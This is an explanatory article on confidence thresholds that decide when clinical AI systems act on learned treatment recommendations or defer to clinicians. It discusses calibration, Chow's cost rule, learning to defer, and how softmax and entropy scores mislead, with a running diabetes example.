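# Confidence thresholds for acting on learned treatment recommendations, and whether the confidence is calibrated

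## What does a confidence gate decide?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to good results over time. It seems well suited to medicine because doctors repeatedly adjust treatment as a patient changes. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews attempts in sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, cancer and blood-glucose control, and finds that most of the reported progress is far from routine use.

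A confidence gate is one safeguard that researchers propose for programs that learn to recommend treatments. The program gives each recommendation a confidence score, and the gate compares the score with a threshold, usually written τ (tau). If the score is at or above τ, the system acts on the recommendation or shows it to a clinician. If the score is below τ, the gate abstains, meaning that it withholds the recommendation and leaves the decision to a fallback, which can be a clinician, a guideline or a default action. When the fallback is a clinician, the system is said to defer.

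A confidence gate determines whether the program's choice of treatment is used. The simplest gate relies on a single number, so the meaning of that number matters a lot.

### One patient, one recommendation

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes metformin. Her HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, is 8.2%, and her doctor wants it below 7%. The clinic's system can recommend three options: change nothing, raise the metformin dose, or add an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine.

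1. The system reads her HbA1c, blood pressure, kidney function and current drugs from the record. Together these make up her *state*.
2. A *policy*, which is a rule that maps a patient's state to an action, returns "add the SGLT2 inhibitor".
3. The system attaches a score of 0.8 to that option and 0.1 to each of the others.
4. The clinic has set τ at 0.7, and 0.8 is above it.
5. The recommendation appears on the doctor's screen. With a score of 0.6 the screen would have stayed blank and the doctor would have decided without it.

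The policy behind step 2 is learned from records of earlier patients, whose clinicians decided their treatment. Those clinicians' past practice, treated as a rule for choosing actions, is the *behaviour policy*. To improve on it, the program needs a *reward*, a number that measures how well treatment went. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for chronic disease. For a patient with diabetes, it gives some reward when HbA1c drops by at least 1.0 percentage point, adds more at a later milestone and again when the patient reaches lasting control, and subtracts a penalty for each action.

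The program then estimates a *Q-value* for every pair of state and action: the total future reward to expect from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program goes through the recorded steps one at a time. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and the program moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

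r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. After many passes the policy simply picks the action with the highest Q-value. Doing all this from recorded decisions and outcomes, without trying new actions on anyone, is *offline reinforcement learning*. Zhao notes that most healthcare work is offline, because unsafe experimentation on patients is unacceptable.

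A policy learned offline may favour actions that clinicians rarely took in a given state, and the records offer the least evidence about those actions. It can also do worse than the clinicians. In a simulation of type 2 diabetes by Singh and colleagues, ordinary offline Q-learning brought 16% of patients under control, against 27% for the simulated clinicians who had generated its data. A version that learned more from the better-performing clinicians, with reward only at the end of the course, reached 42%. The patients were synthetic, so the exact figures matter little, but the risk of doing worse than clinicians is a reason to want a gate.

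In step 3, a reinforcement learner also needs a further step to produce a score like 0.8, because a Q-value is an expected reward, not a probability of being right.

### What counts as right

A gate's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it accepts the recommendation, and its *selective accuracy* is the accuracy of the recommendations it accepts. If the clinic has 1,000 such visits and the gate accepts 400 recommendations, of which 340 are right, coverage is 40% and selective accuracy is 85%. Raising τ lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Whether a higher τ is worth any lost coverage depends on how harmful an error is compared with a needless deferral.

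No one can check directly whether the treatment recommended for the woman with diabetes is the right one. Her doctor will see how she does on the treatment she gets, but never how she would have done on the other two. Researchers therefore use a substitute for the right answer.

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) counts a recommendation as right if it matches the anti-seizure regimen that the treating physician selected. That choice reflects clinical judgement, the local formulary and what patients can afford. A perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance that the treating physician would have prescribed the same regimen, not an 80% chance that the regimen is the best one.

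*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much difference the treatment would make to each patient. Its framework recommends only where benefit looks fairly certain, and it doesn't use a probability that the recommendation is right. It first defers patients outside the region of overlap, meaning that the records lack comparable people on both treatments. It then defers those with high statistical uncertainty or high causal uncertainty, which is doubt about unrecorded reasons why some patients got one treatment and some the other. In one analysis, this second step deferred an additional 139 patients out of 481.

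### Ranking and calibration

Given an agreed meaning of "right", a confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is *calibrated* if stated confidence matches observed frequency, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out right. It *ranks* cases well if those with higher scores are right more often, whatever the values of the scores.

The usual summary of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

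ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here are three invented scores for the same 20 recommendations. Nine of the ten recommendations for straightforward patients are right, and five of the ten for complicated patients are right.

| Score | Straightforward (9 of 10 right) | Complicated (5 of 10 right) | ECE | Gate at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ranks well, badly calibrated | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.27 | accepts 20, 70% right |
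| B: calibrated, does not rank | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | accepts none |
| C: calibrated and ranks well | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | accepts 10, 90% right |

Score B has an ECE of zero but is useless for gating. It gives every patient the same confidence, so no threshold can separate the straightforward cases from the complicated ones. Score A is very overconfident, yet with a threshold of 0.97 it would accept the same ten cases as score C. A clinic would have to check the scores against outcomes to know to choose 0.97. If it took the scores at face value and set the threshold at 0.8, it would accept every case.

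Real measurements show the same split between calibration and ranking. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a gate to existing medical language models. On 3,683 test questions from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option medical entrance-exam questions, the method cut PubMedBERT's ECE from 0.255 to 0.023. Ranking was measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which tracks the error rate among accepted answers as coverage grows (lower is better). That area went from 0.376 to 0.392, so ranking was no better and perhaps slightly worse.

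Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, divides the model's raw outputs by one constant, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. It left the ranking measure almost unchanged, at 0.375. But at τ = 0.7, the uncorrected model accepted 54% of the questions and got 57% of those right, while the corrected model accepted 22% and got 72% of those right. A value of τ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which confidence scale it applies to.

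### The entropy gate

The gate in *MedBayes-Lite* is a good example of how much the scale matters. The system first runs the model several times (15 in the main experiments) with random parts of the network switched off, and averages the resulting probabilities. It can then apply temperature scaling. From the final probabilities p₁, …, p_K over K options it computes the entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, and converts it into a confidence score:

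H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

C(p) = 1 − H(p) / log K

Entropy is highest, at log K, when all K options are equally likely, so C(p) is 0 in that case and 1 when one option is certain. The gate accepts the most probable option if C(p) ≥ τ and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses the same comparison, C ≥ τ, for an agent that answers queries about patient records, where τ can be adjusted to trade usefulness against safety.

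Now put the diabetic patient through the entropy gate, again with τ = 0.7.

| Probabilities of the three options | C(p) | Decision at τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.42 | withhold |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.64 | withhold |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.70 | accept |

Her recommendation, which passed easily when the score was the probability of the top option, now fails by a wide margin. Even an option at 90% fails if the other two split the remainder evenly; it would need a little over 92% to pass. In the last row, the top option is also at 90%, but the recommendation narrowly passes because the remaining 10% all goes to one alternative, which makes the distribution more concentrated. There is no obvious clinical reason to treat those two patients differently.

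C(p) also depends on the number of options. If the top option has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, C(p) is about 0.53 with two options and 0.69 with four. C(p) can still serve as a score, as can any increasing function of concentration, but a value of 0.7 does not mean that the recommendation is right 70% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues define their gate on C(p), but their results tables give τ without naming the scale. The values look more like thresholds on the top option's probability. With four options, C(p) ≥ 0.7 requires the top option to have a probability of at least 85%, so a well-calibrated model should be right at least 85% of the time on accepted cases. They report a selective accuracy of 82% for PubMedBERT at 0.7. This is only suggestive, because a model with low average calibration error can still have larger errors on the few accepted cases.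 But anyone who used 0.7 from the tables in the formula might get a much stricter gate than the one in the experiments.

Concentration can also miss changes in numeric values. When Hossain and colleagues altered the numbers in 300 exam questions, average confidence changed by only 0.001. They count this as a limitation for dosing and laboratory results, and it seems a serious one, because a mistyped creatinine value could lead to a wrong dose while hardly changing the score.

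The score also does not distinguish between reasons for doubt. A flat distribution can mean that the evidence leaves several treatments open, or that the model has seen few patients like this one. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribers what a system should show them when it hands over a case. They preferred a summary of the competing options when the case itself was ambiguous, but leaned towards no recommendation when the model had seen few similar patients. A gate that uses only C(p) has no basis for choosing between these two responses.

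### Routing to three outcomes

Singh and colleagues propose a supervisory layer with three possible results instead of two. The result depends on confidence, but also on the type of action, its risk, and whether the patient resembles those in the training data.

- Autonomous execution: the system goes ahead without a clinician. This covers operational actions only, such as booking a follow-up visit or sending a refill reminder, and only with high confidence, low risk, a familiar kind of patient, and the rules on consent and contact frequency satisfied.
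- Clinician review with a default: the system shows a recommended decision and proceeds with it if the clinician does not answer within a set window. The example is a standard step-up in medication for an indication that guidelines support.
- Clinician decision required: nothing happens until a clinician has reviewed the case. Low confidence leads here, as do high risk, unusual patients and new medications.

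For the woman with diabetes, this layer makes the score of 0.8 nearly irrelevant. The SGLT2 inhibitor would be a new drug for her, so her doctor has to decide however high the confidence is. If the policy had recommended a higher metformin dose, the case could have gone to review with a default. A reminder about her next blood test could go out automatically.

Review with a default deserves some suspicion because it carries out the program's recommendation when the clinician doesn't reply, whereas an ordinary gate would withhold it. In a busy clinic that answers few prompts, the program would in effect prescribe routine intensifications autonomously. Its coverage would also depend on how often clinicians reply, so it couldn't be calculated from scores and thresholds alone. Singh and colleagues expect decisions to move towards more autonomy as the system builds a track record, but they leave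 open when that would be safe.

### Blending with a guideline

*Systems and methods for training multi-armed bandit models* (Afrasiabi, Choudhury and colleagues, August 2025), a patent assigned to UnitedHealth Group, uses a confidence score differently. It describes a multi-armed bandit, a simpler relative of the learner above that picks one option at a time and does not plan through later states. The bandit keeps a probability distribution over the reward of each treatment. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws one random value from each distribution and takes the treatment with the highest draw.

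In the patent's first claim, the bandit and clinical guidelines each produce a recommendation for a patient. The method computes a confidence score for the bandit's recommendation, combines the two recommendations into a hybrid using that score, and trains the bandit on the hybrid. Presumably a low score pulls the hybrid towards the guideline, although the claim does not specify how the blending works. The claim includes no threshold and no step at which the system abstains. The score affects what the bandit learns, but the claimed method does not check confidence when it makes a recommendation for a new patient, so this is not a gate in the sense of the other designs.

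### What is in use

The gates above are research designs, and none of these sources documents one in routine care. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs on benchmark questions and made no claim about clinical safety. Singh and colleagues simulated their learner but not the routing, which would have required modeling how clinicians respond to it. The UnitedHealth patent claims a method but doesn't show that the company uses it. In the epilepsy work, the researchers chose thresholds on held-out data to show the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. A clinic would have to fix τ in advance, recheck it as its patients change, and arrange for someone to review the deferred cases.

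Utah is already piloting a program in which an AI agent processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions, covering 192 drugs, according to LaRocco and colleagues. They cite the program as a reason to require confidence gates, but don't present it as an example of one. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared no autonomous prescribing service. The only published prospective trial they know of is daGOAT, in which an algorithm prescribed an immunosuppressant against graft-versus-host disease, a complication of transplants, and a physician could veto each prescription. Unlike a gate based on a confidence score, such a veto depends on the physician's attention.

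They also cite a 2021 review by Kompa, Snoek and Beam, which found that four widely cited medical models already deployed had no way to abstain. Most of the 136 prescribers in their own survey would not permit autonomous prescribing without a mechanism that escalates low-confidence cases. The respondents were recruited through institutional mailing lists and were judging a hypothetical agent, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But more than 83% opposed new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off, even for low-risk drugs.

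## Where should the threshold be set?

The clinic in the diabetes example set τ at 0.7, but it could have chosen 0.6 or 0.9. The standard approach in decision theory is to calculate the threshold from how bad mistakes and deferrals are.

### Chow's rule

The idea of setting a threshold by weighing errors against abstentions comes from early work on character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned weights to correct readings, errors and rejections, where the machine declines to name a character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In a better-known 1970 paper, Chow stated what is now called *Chow's rule*, under which the machine abstains whenever the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining.

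Suppose a right action costs nothing, a wrong action costs w and a deferral costs d. If the recommendation is right with probability p, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) · w

expected cost of deferring = d

Acting is at least as cheap as deferring when (1 − p) · w ≤ d, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − d/w

If a wrong prescription is four times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 0.75. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.90. The clinic can therefore set the threshold by deciding how many deferrals it would accept to avoid one wrong prescription, without putting a number on the harm of either.

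The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio of d to w from a given threshold. A threshold of 0.7 implies that d is 30% of w, so the clinic would accept only about three deferrals to prevent one error. Three seems low if a wrong choice could put the patient in hospital.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to language-model agents that answer questions by querying a database of intensive-care records. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding an answer that the database could have supplied earns nothing. The agent should therefore deliver its answer when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is at least λ/(1 + λ). This matches Chow's rule because withholding earns one point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer earns 1 + λ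 points less. For λ = 1, 4 and 9, the thresholds are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

At λ = 1, the full system, which also screens out unanswerable questions, raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers from 54% to 69%, while coverage fell from 84% to 55%. The average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. At λ = 9, GPT-4o scored −3.02 without the system. With it, GPT-4o withheld almost every answer and scored 0.03, the same as refusing every question, so the agent was not worth using at those stakes.

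### When the clinician can also be wrong

Chow's d is a flat fee, but a deferred patient still has to be treated by someone, and that person makes mistakes too. Let q be the probability that the clinician is right, and let r be the cost of the review or the delay (not the reward in the Q-learning formula). If the clinician's errors cost as much as the program's, then

expected cost of deferring = (1 − q) · w + r

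Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − p) · w ≤ (1 − q) · w + r, or

p ≥ q − r/w

If the clinician is perfect, q is 1 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule with d = r. Otherwise, the program can be less accurate than the clinician by up to r/w and still be the better choice, because using it avoids a review.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the same result for a model that can pass cases to a more expensive one. The first model should pass a case on only if the second model's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of the call. They point out that an earlier result by Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), is the special case in which the call has no cost. Mozannar and Sontag work on *learning to defer*, which models how well the expert performs. Doku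 (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, analyses a simpler gate that falls back on a default without such a model.

A clinic may also have several fallbacks. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert charges a fee, and the system can buy extra information for the expert it selects. The information is worth buying exactly when it reduces the expert's expected loss from errors by more than its price. For example, a clinic might order a laboratory test before a specialist sees the patient.

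Here are some thresholds for w = 100 and r = 5:

| Clinician right (q) | Expected cost of deferring | Threshold (q − r/w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 0.95 |

The clinician's accuracy affects the threshold more than the price of the review does. Doubling r to 10 would lower each threshold by only 0.05, while the threshold differs by 0.15 between a clinician who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 95% of the time.

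### A wrong threshold and a wrong score

Suppose the clinic sets τ at 0.90 because that sounds safe, and its clinicians are right 80% of the time. If a recommendation has a true p of 0.85, the gate defers to a clinician. Deferring has an expected loss of 25, while acting would have had an expected loss of 15, so the threshold leaves the patient worse off on average.

A threshold of 0.90 would be correct with these clinicians only if r were −10, meaning that a review had value in itself, or if the clinicians' errors did less harm than the program's. The second condition is possible, for example if doctors follow up their own decisions more closely, but the clinic should then include the difference in harm explicitly in its calculation.

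Now suppose the clinic has the right threshold, 0.75, but its model is overconfident and gives a score of 0.80 to recommendations that are right 65% of the time. The clinic acts on these recommendations because they score above the threshold. The expected loss is 35, compared with 25 for deferring.

Both mistakes have an expected loss of 10. Whenever the gate makes the wrong choice, the expected loss is w times the distance between the true p and the correct threshold, and that distance is 0.10 in both cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a general version of this. The expected loss is therefore small when the true p is close to the threshold, and treating a true 0.74 as 0.76 loses only 1.

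Applying a confidence threshold doesn't require an exact probability, only knowing which side of the threshold it falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Expected calibration error is a poor guide here because it can be low even when scores near the threshold, such as those around 0.75, are badly wrong, and it can be high even when the errors don't change any decision.

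It makes little sense for one team to choose the threshold and another to calibrate the model separately. A clinic that finds that recommendations scored 0.80 are right only 65% of the time can either recalibrate the scores and keep the threshold at 0.75, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to the raw score at which recommendations are right 75% of the time. Doing both would correct for the same overconfidence twice. Song and colleagues recalibrate first, by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, and then apply the threshold derived from the costs.

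### What the formula assumes

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities for each case are known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities can make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For treatments, that might mean a separate threshold for each drug.

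A score can be calibrated without giving the true probability for each patient. With a threshold of 0.75, a gate using the calibrated score B from the earlier example would defer every patient, even the straightforward ones.

**A fallback that is equally good for everyone.** The formula allows q to differ between patients, but a single fixed threshold does not. Take two groups, again with w = 100 and r = 5:

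| Group | Program right (p) | Clinician right (q) | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the clinician | 0.70 | 0.95 | 30 | 10 |
| Hard for everyone | 0.60 | 0.55 | 40 | 50 |

The gate should defer the first group and act on the second. No single threshold on p can do that, because any threshold high enough to defer the first group also defers the second. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence alone is sufficient if ranking cases by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q. This condition holds when q is constant, but it may not hold when the fallback is good at only some kinds of case. I expect it to fail fairly often in medicine, because specialists are better at cases in their own field.

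The clinician's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If q fell by the same 11 points, a threshold of 0.75 would drop to about 0.64. Their system, tested on simulated experts, adjusts by tracking whether the expert's recent decisions were correct. It would be harder to use for treatment, where the clinic may never learn whether the clinician's choice was right.

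The formula assumes that w and r are known, but both probably vary between patients. A wrong dose is more dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, and a delay does more harm in sepsis than in a routine diabetes visit. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the rule in which the penalty for abstaining differs from case to case. Setting r still requires measuring the harm that deferrals do in real clinics rather than guessing it.

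A clinic that can't estimate r may still know how many cases its staff can review. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, limiting the share of deferred cases is equivalent to setting some penalty per deferral. If the staff can review 30% of cases, the clinic can defer the 30% where review helps most. It should then check whether the penalty implied by that cutoff is sensible. A very high penalty means that the clinic has too few reviewers, rather than that the program is good.

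The formula treats each recommendation as if nothing came after it. If the gate withholds a drug from the woman with diabetes, her HbA1c will have changed by her next visit, which may be three months away. A wrong dose that her doctor can correct next week also does much less harm than an irreversible one. In principle, w and r could include all later consequences, but they would then depend on the policy that treats her afterwards. Mou and colleagues mention a sequential form of learning to defer, published by Joshi and colleagues in 2023, that uses reinforcement learning to plan when to hand over.

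**A clear meaning of "right".** The formula treats every wrong action as equally bad, but the second-best drug may be almost as good as the best one or much worse. Acting on a recommendation with a 55% chance of being best could therefore be safe when the alternative is almost as good, while acting on one with a 90% chance could be reckless when being wrong means giving a much worse drug.

Comparing expected outcomes is often more useful. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider two treatments whose expected outcomes for a patient differ by Δ. A policy that abstains receives the average of the two outcomes, as it would from a coin toss, plus a small bonus b. Choosing the better treatment beats the coin toss by |Δ|/2, so acting is worthwhile when |Δ| is greater than 2b.

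Since nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, Sawarni and colleagues reweight the recorded outcomes by how likely each patient was to get the treatment they got. Their algorithm uses half of the data to find the best-performing policy and others that do nearly as well. It then builds candidate policies, each of which abstains wherever one of the near-best policies disagrees with the best, and selects among them using the other half of the data.

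Sawarni and colleagues' rule abstains when the treatments are nearly equivalent, because they assume that abstaining is always slightly better than a coin toss. The cost formula can favor acting in the same situation, because it counts the clinician's time as a cost. A more general rule covers both cases: act if the expected outcome of the recommended treatment is at least the expected outcome under the fallback, minus the cost of using the fallback. When the fallback is the clinician's usual choice, one can also test the difference in expected outcomes statistically.

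### Thresholds fixed by convention

Some systems derive one threshold from the penalties for different errors and set another by a different method. *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) presents a program that reads interview transcripts or social-media posts and recommends either routine follow-up or further screening for depression. The paper assigns a penalty of 2 to a missed case and 1 to a needless screening. If p is the probability of depression, recommending screening has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and not recommending it has an expected penalty of 2p. The program should therefore recommend screening when p is above 1/3. Saidi and Almulla describe the 2:1 ratio as an experimental penalty, not a measured clinical cost, but they state it explicitly, so readers can dispute it.

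The program makes 30 predictions with random parts of the network switched off, and abstains if their variance exceeds 0.025. It also abstains if a measure of how much symptom evidence the text contains falls below 0.30. Saidi and Almulla chose both cutoffs on development data to balance reliability against coverage, without listing a cost for abstaining. The program abstained in 8.7% of cases.

What would a rule based on costs do instead? Suppose abstaining costs 0.4 on the same scale. The cheaper of the two recommendations costs more than 0.4 whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the program should abstain in that range. The variance rule can do nearly the reverse:

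- A person with a stable estimate of 0.35 gets a recommendation for screening, at an expected cost of 0.65. The highest possible cost under this scheme is about 0.67.
- A person whose predictions average 0.90 but vary too much gets no recommendation, although screening would have an expected cost of only 0.10 if the 0.90 is accurate.

Checking the variance is reasonable, because unstable predictions are a reason to doubt the 0.90. But the check does not account for the consequences of abstaining, so the reported figures cannot show whether 8.7% is too many abstentions or too few.

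The penalties also depend on what the program predicts. In the interview data, Saidi and Almulla count a person as depressed if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire. The penalty of 2 therefore applies to missing a score of 10 or more, which may not be the same as missing someone who needs treatment.

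## What does a reinforcement learner's confidence number measure?

The cost formula needs p, but developers of a reinforcement learner have to derive a confidence score from its Q-values or policy. The table lists five ways to do this. Here a₁ is the recommended action in state s, a₂ is the runner-up, and T is a constant the developers choose.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
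| Action probability | π(s, a₁) | How often the policy would pick a₁ |
| Softmax over Q-values | exp(Q(s, a₁)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T) | How far Q(s, a₁) stands above the other Q-values, on a scale set by T |
| Margin | Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) | Expected reward lost by taking the runner-up |
| Visit share | N(s, a₁) / N(s) | Share of simulations, or of past records, in which a₁ came next |
| Ensemble disagreement | Standard deviation of Q₁(s, a₁), …, Q_K(s, a₁) | How much K separately trained networks differ |

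None of these is the probability that a₁ is the right treatment. Some can still be useful for deciding when to act on a recommendation, but only after someone has compared them with patient outcomes.

### Calibration needs an observable event

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) study robots that follow written instructions. They calibrate confidence against whether the robot completes its task, which an observer can record. For the woman with diabetes, a clinic could record whether her doctor prescribes the recommended drug, or whether her HbA1c falls below 7% after she starts it, but not whether the drug was the best of her three options.

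The probability of a good outcome also differs from the probability that the recommendation is right. A very sick patient might have a 30% chance of recovery on the best treatment and 10% on any other. A score perfectly calibrated to recovery would be 0.3 for the best treatment, so a threshold of 0.7 would withhold a correct recommendation.

*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an event of the same kind for language-model agents that call software tools. It defines the value of a tool call as the probability that the whole task succeeds if the agent makes that call. The logs have the same gap as medical records, because they contain only the call the agent made.

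Margins and standard deviations are amounts of reward, so they have no event of their own. A margin of 0.02 can't be right 2% of the time. A clinic can still group past cases by margin and count how often each group reached the target. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve. It fits

g(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β)))

to past scores c and their outcomes, by choosing α and β. The result is a probability of whichever event the clinic recorded. With α above zero the curve keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't repair a score that ranks them badly.

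### Action probability

The meaning of an action probability depends on how the policy learned. If it learned by imitating clinicians, the probability estimates how likely a clinician is to choose that action, and the clinic can check that estimate against what its clinicians do. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use such an estimate to exclude treatments that clinicians would rarely give. A treatment with a high value is common practice, but not necessarily a good one.

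If the policy learned by maximising reward, its probabilities tend towards 0 and 1. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single course of action unless training includes a term that keeps choices spread out. Courses of action that tie for best could share the probability. If the expected reward is 0.62 for one drug and 0.60 for another, the optimal policy would therefore pick the first with probability 1, despite the tiny difference.

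Zollo and Zemel tested how well action probabilities predict success, using four robot models in simulation with 500 trials per test suite. Each movement has several components, such as wrist rotation and grip, and the confidence score is the average probability of the chosen components. In the six settings where the researchers tracked the main model through its tasks, calibration improved until about halfway and then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a robot can make an irreversible mistake, such as knocking over a bottle, and still assign a high probability to its next movement. Similarly, a treatment policy could assign a probability of 0.95 to the usual next dose even when no dose will save the patient.

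Action probabilities may not even rank the options correctly. In a pilot analysis, Li and colleagues looked at points where their agents could have called different tools. At 49% of these points, the tool the model preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative in the same context. With two tools to choose from, picking at random would do about as well. Some of the mismatches could be noise, because success rates based on a few episodes are unreliable.

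### Softmax and temperature

A softmax turns Q-values into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. The constant T, called the *temperature*, controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between the Q-values. Suppose the woman's Q-values are 0.62 for the SGLT2 inhibitor, 0.60 for more metformin and 0.58 for no change.

| Temperature | Score of the SGLT2 inhibitor | Gate at τ = 0.7 |
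|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | withhold |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | withhold |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | withhold |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | accept |

The evidence about the patient is the same in every row, but the decision changes at a temperature of about 0.018. Nothing about her makes a temperature of 0.01 more correct than 0.02. Developers often choose the temperature for other reasons, such as how much a program should explore during training.

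Changing the units of the reward has the same effect. If the program earned 100 points for success instead of 1, the Q-values would be 62, 60 and 58, and a temperature of 1 would give a confidence of 0.87. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020), a study of sepsis, gives 100 points for survival and −100 for death in hospital, but another team might use 1 and 0.

The softmax scores also don't reflect how good the options are overall. Q-values of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 produce the same scores as 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, although the first set indicates a much worse outlook.

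A clinic can fit T on held-out cases, as in temperature scaling, but only if those cases are labeled with the right action. If the labels are the treating doctors' choices, as in the epilepsy work, the fitted score estimates how likely an action is to match what those doctors chose.

### A controller with 729 options

When M options have similar Q-values, the softmax gives each a score of about 1/M. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a confidence score, though in a non-clinical setting. Before each task, a controller configures a language-model agent by choosing one of three options for each of six settings (prompt, tools, memory, planning, checking and maximum number of steps), which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible configurations. The tasks were synthetic jobs in a customer database, such as merging records, and an automatic check of the database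 determined whether each job had succeeded.

Paul ran two kinds of controller twice each, with 60 episodes per run, 240 episodes in total, and one task per episode. The first was a bandit that estimated the value of each configuration, and its confidence was a softmax over those estimates. The second learned a policy directly with REINFORCE, and its confidence was the probability with which it picked the configuration.

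| Controller | Mean confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.0014 | 0.64 |
| REINFORCE | 0.0014 | 0.58 |

The expected calibration error was 0.607. The mean confidence was nearly equal to 1/729 (0.00137). Each run could try at most 60 of the 729 configurations, so the controllers had little chance to learn which ones were better.

More training wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the score and the success rate refer to different events. Suppose 400 configurations are equally good and each succeeds 64% of the time. A perfect controller could choose among them uniformly at random, so each would have a probability of 1/400 despite its 64% success rate.

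The calibration error also adds little information beyond the success rate. Every confidence is near zero, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly the success rate, which was about 0.61 across the two controllers. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time with the same confidence would have a calibration error of about 0.90, so a better agent would look worse calibrated.

The deployment recipe in the companion paper, *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026), includes escalating to a human when the controller's confidence is low. With this score, a gate at τ = 0.7 would have escalated every task, including the roughly 146 that the agent completed successfully. A gate at τ = 0.2 would have done the same, because a mean of 0.0014 over 120 episodes implies a total of about 0.17, so no single score could have reached 0.2.

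A clinic with this problem might lower τ to about 0.0014, but that would help only if tasks just above the cutoff succeeded more often than tasks just below it. Paul calls the signal uninformative. Recalibrating every score to 0.61 would bring the calibration error close to zero, but all the tasks would then have the same score, as with the useless score B in the earlier example.

Paul suggests fitting a temperature on held-out episodes or using the margin between the two highest values, but tested neither. The study covers one kind of task and one small model, so we can infer little about other systems from its success rates. The 1/M problem is arithmetic, though, and applies to any large set of options with similar scores. For example, Tang and colleagues' sepsis policy chooses among up to 25 dose combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). If all 25 had similar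 Q-values, each would have a softmax score of about 0.04.

### The margin

The margin has a clearer meaning than the softmax. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, a margin of 0.02 means the recommended treatment should save two more patients in every hundred than the runner-up. This assumes the Q-values are accurate.

A small margin often means the choice matters little. Tang and colleagues trained a program on intensive-care records from a cohort of 20,940 patients with sepsis, sorted into 750 health states. The program returns every treatment whose value is within a set percentage of the best, even if the worst treatments it allows are chosen later. With a limit of 5%, half of the states had more than one such treatment. A rule that required a margin above 5% would therefore withhold a recommendation in at least half of the states.

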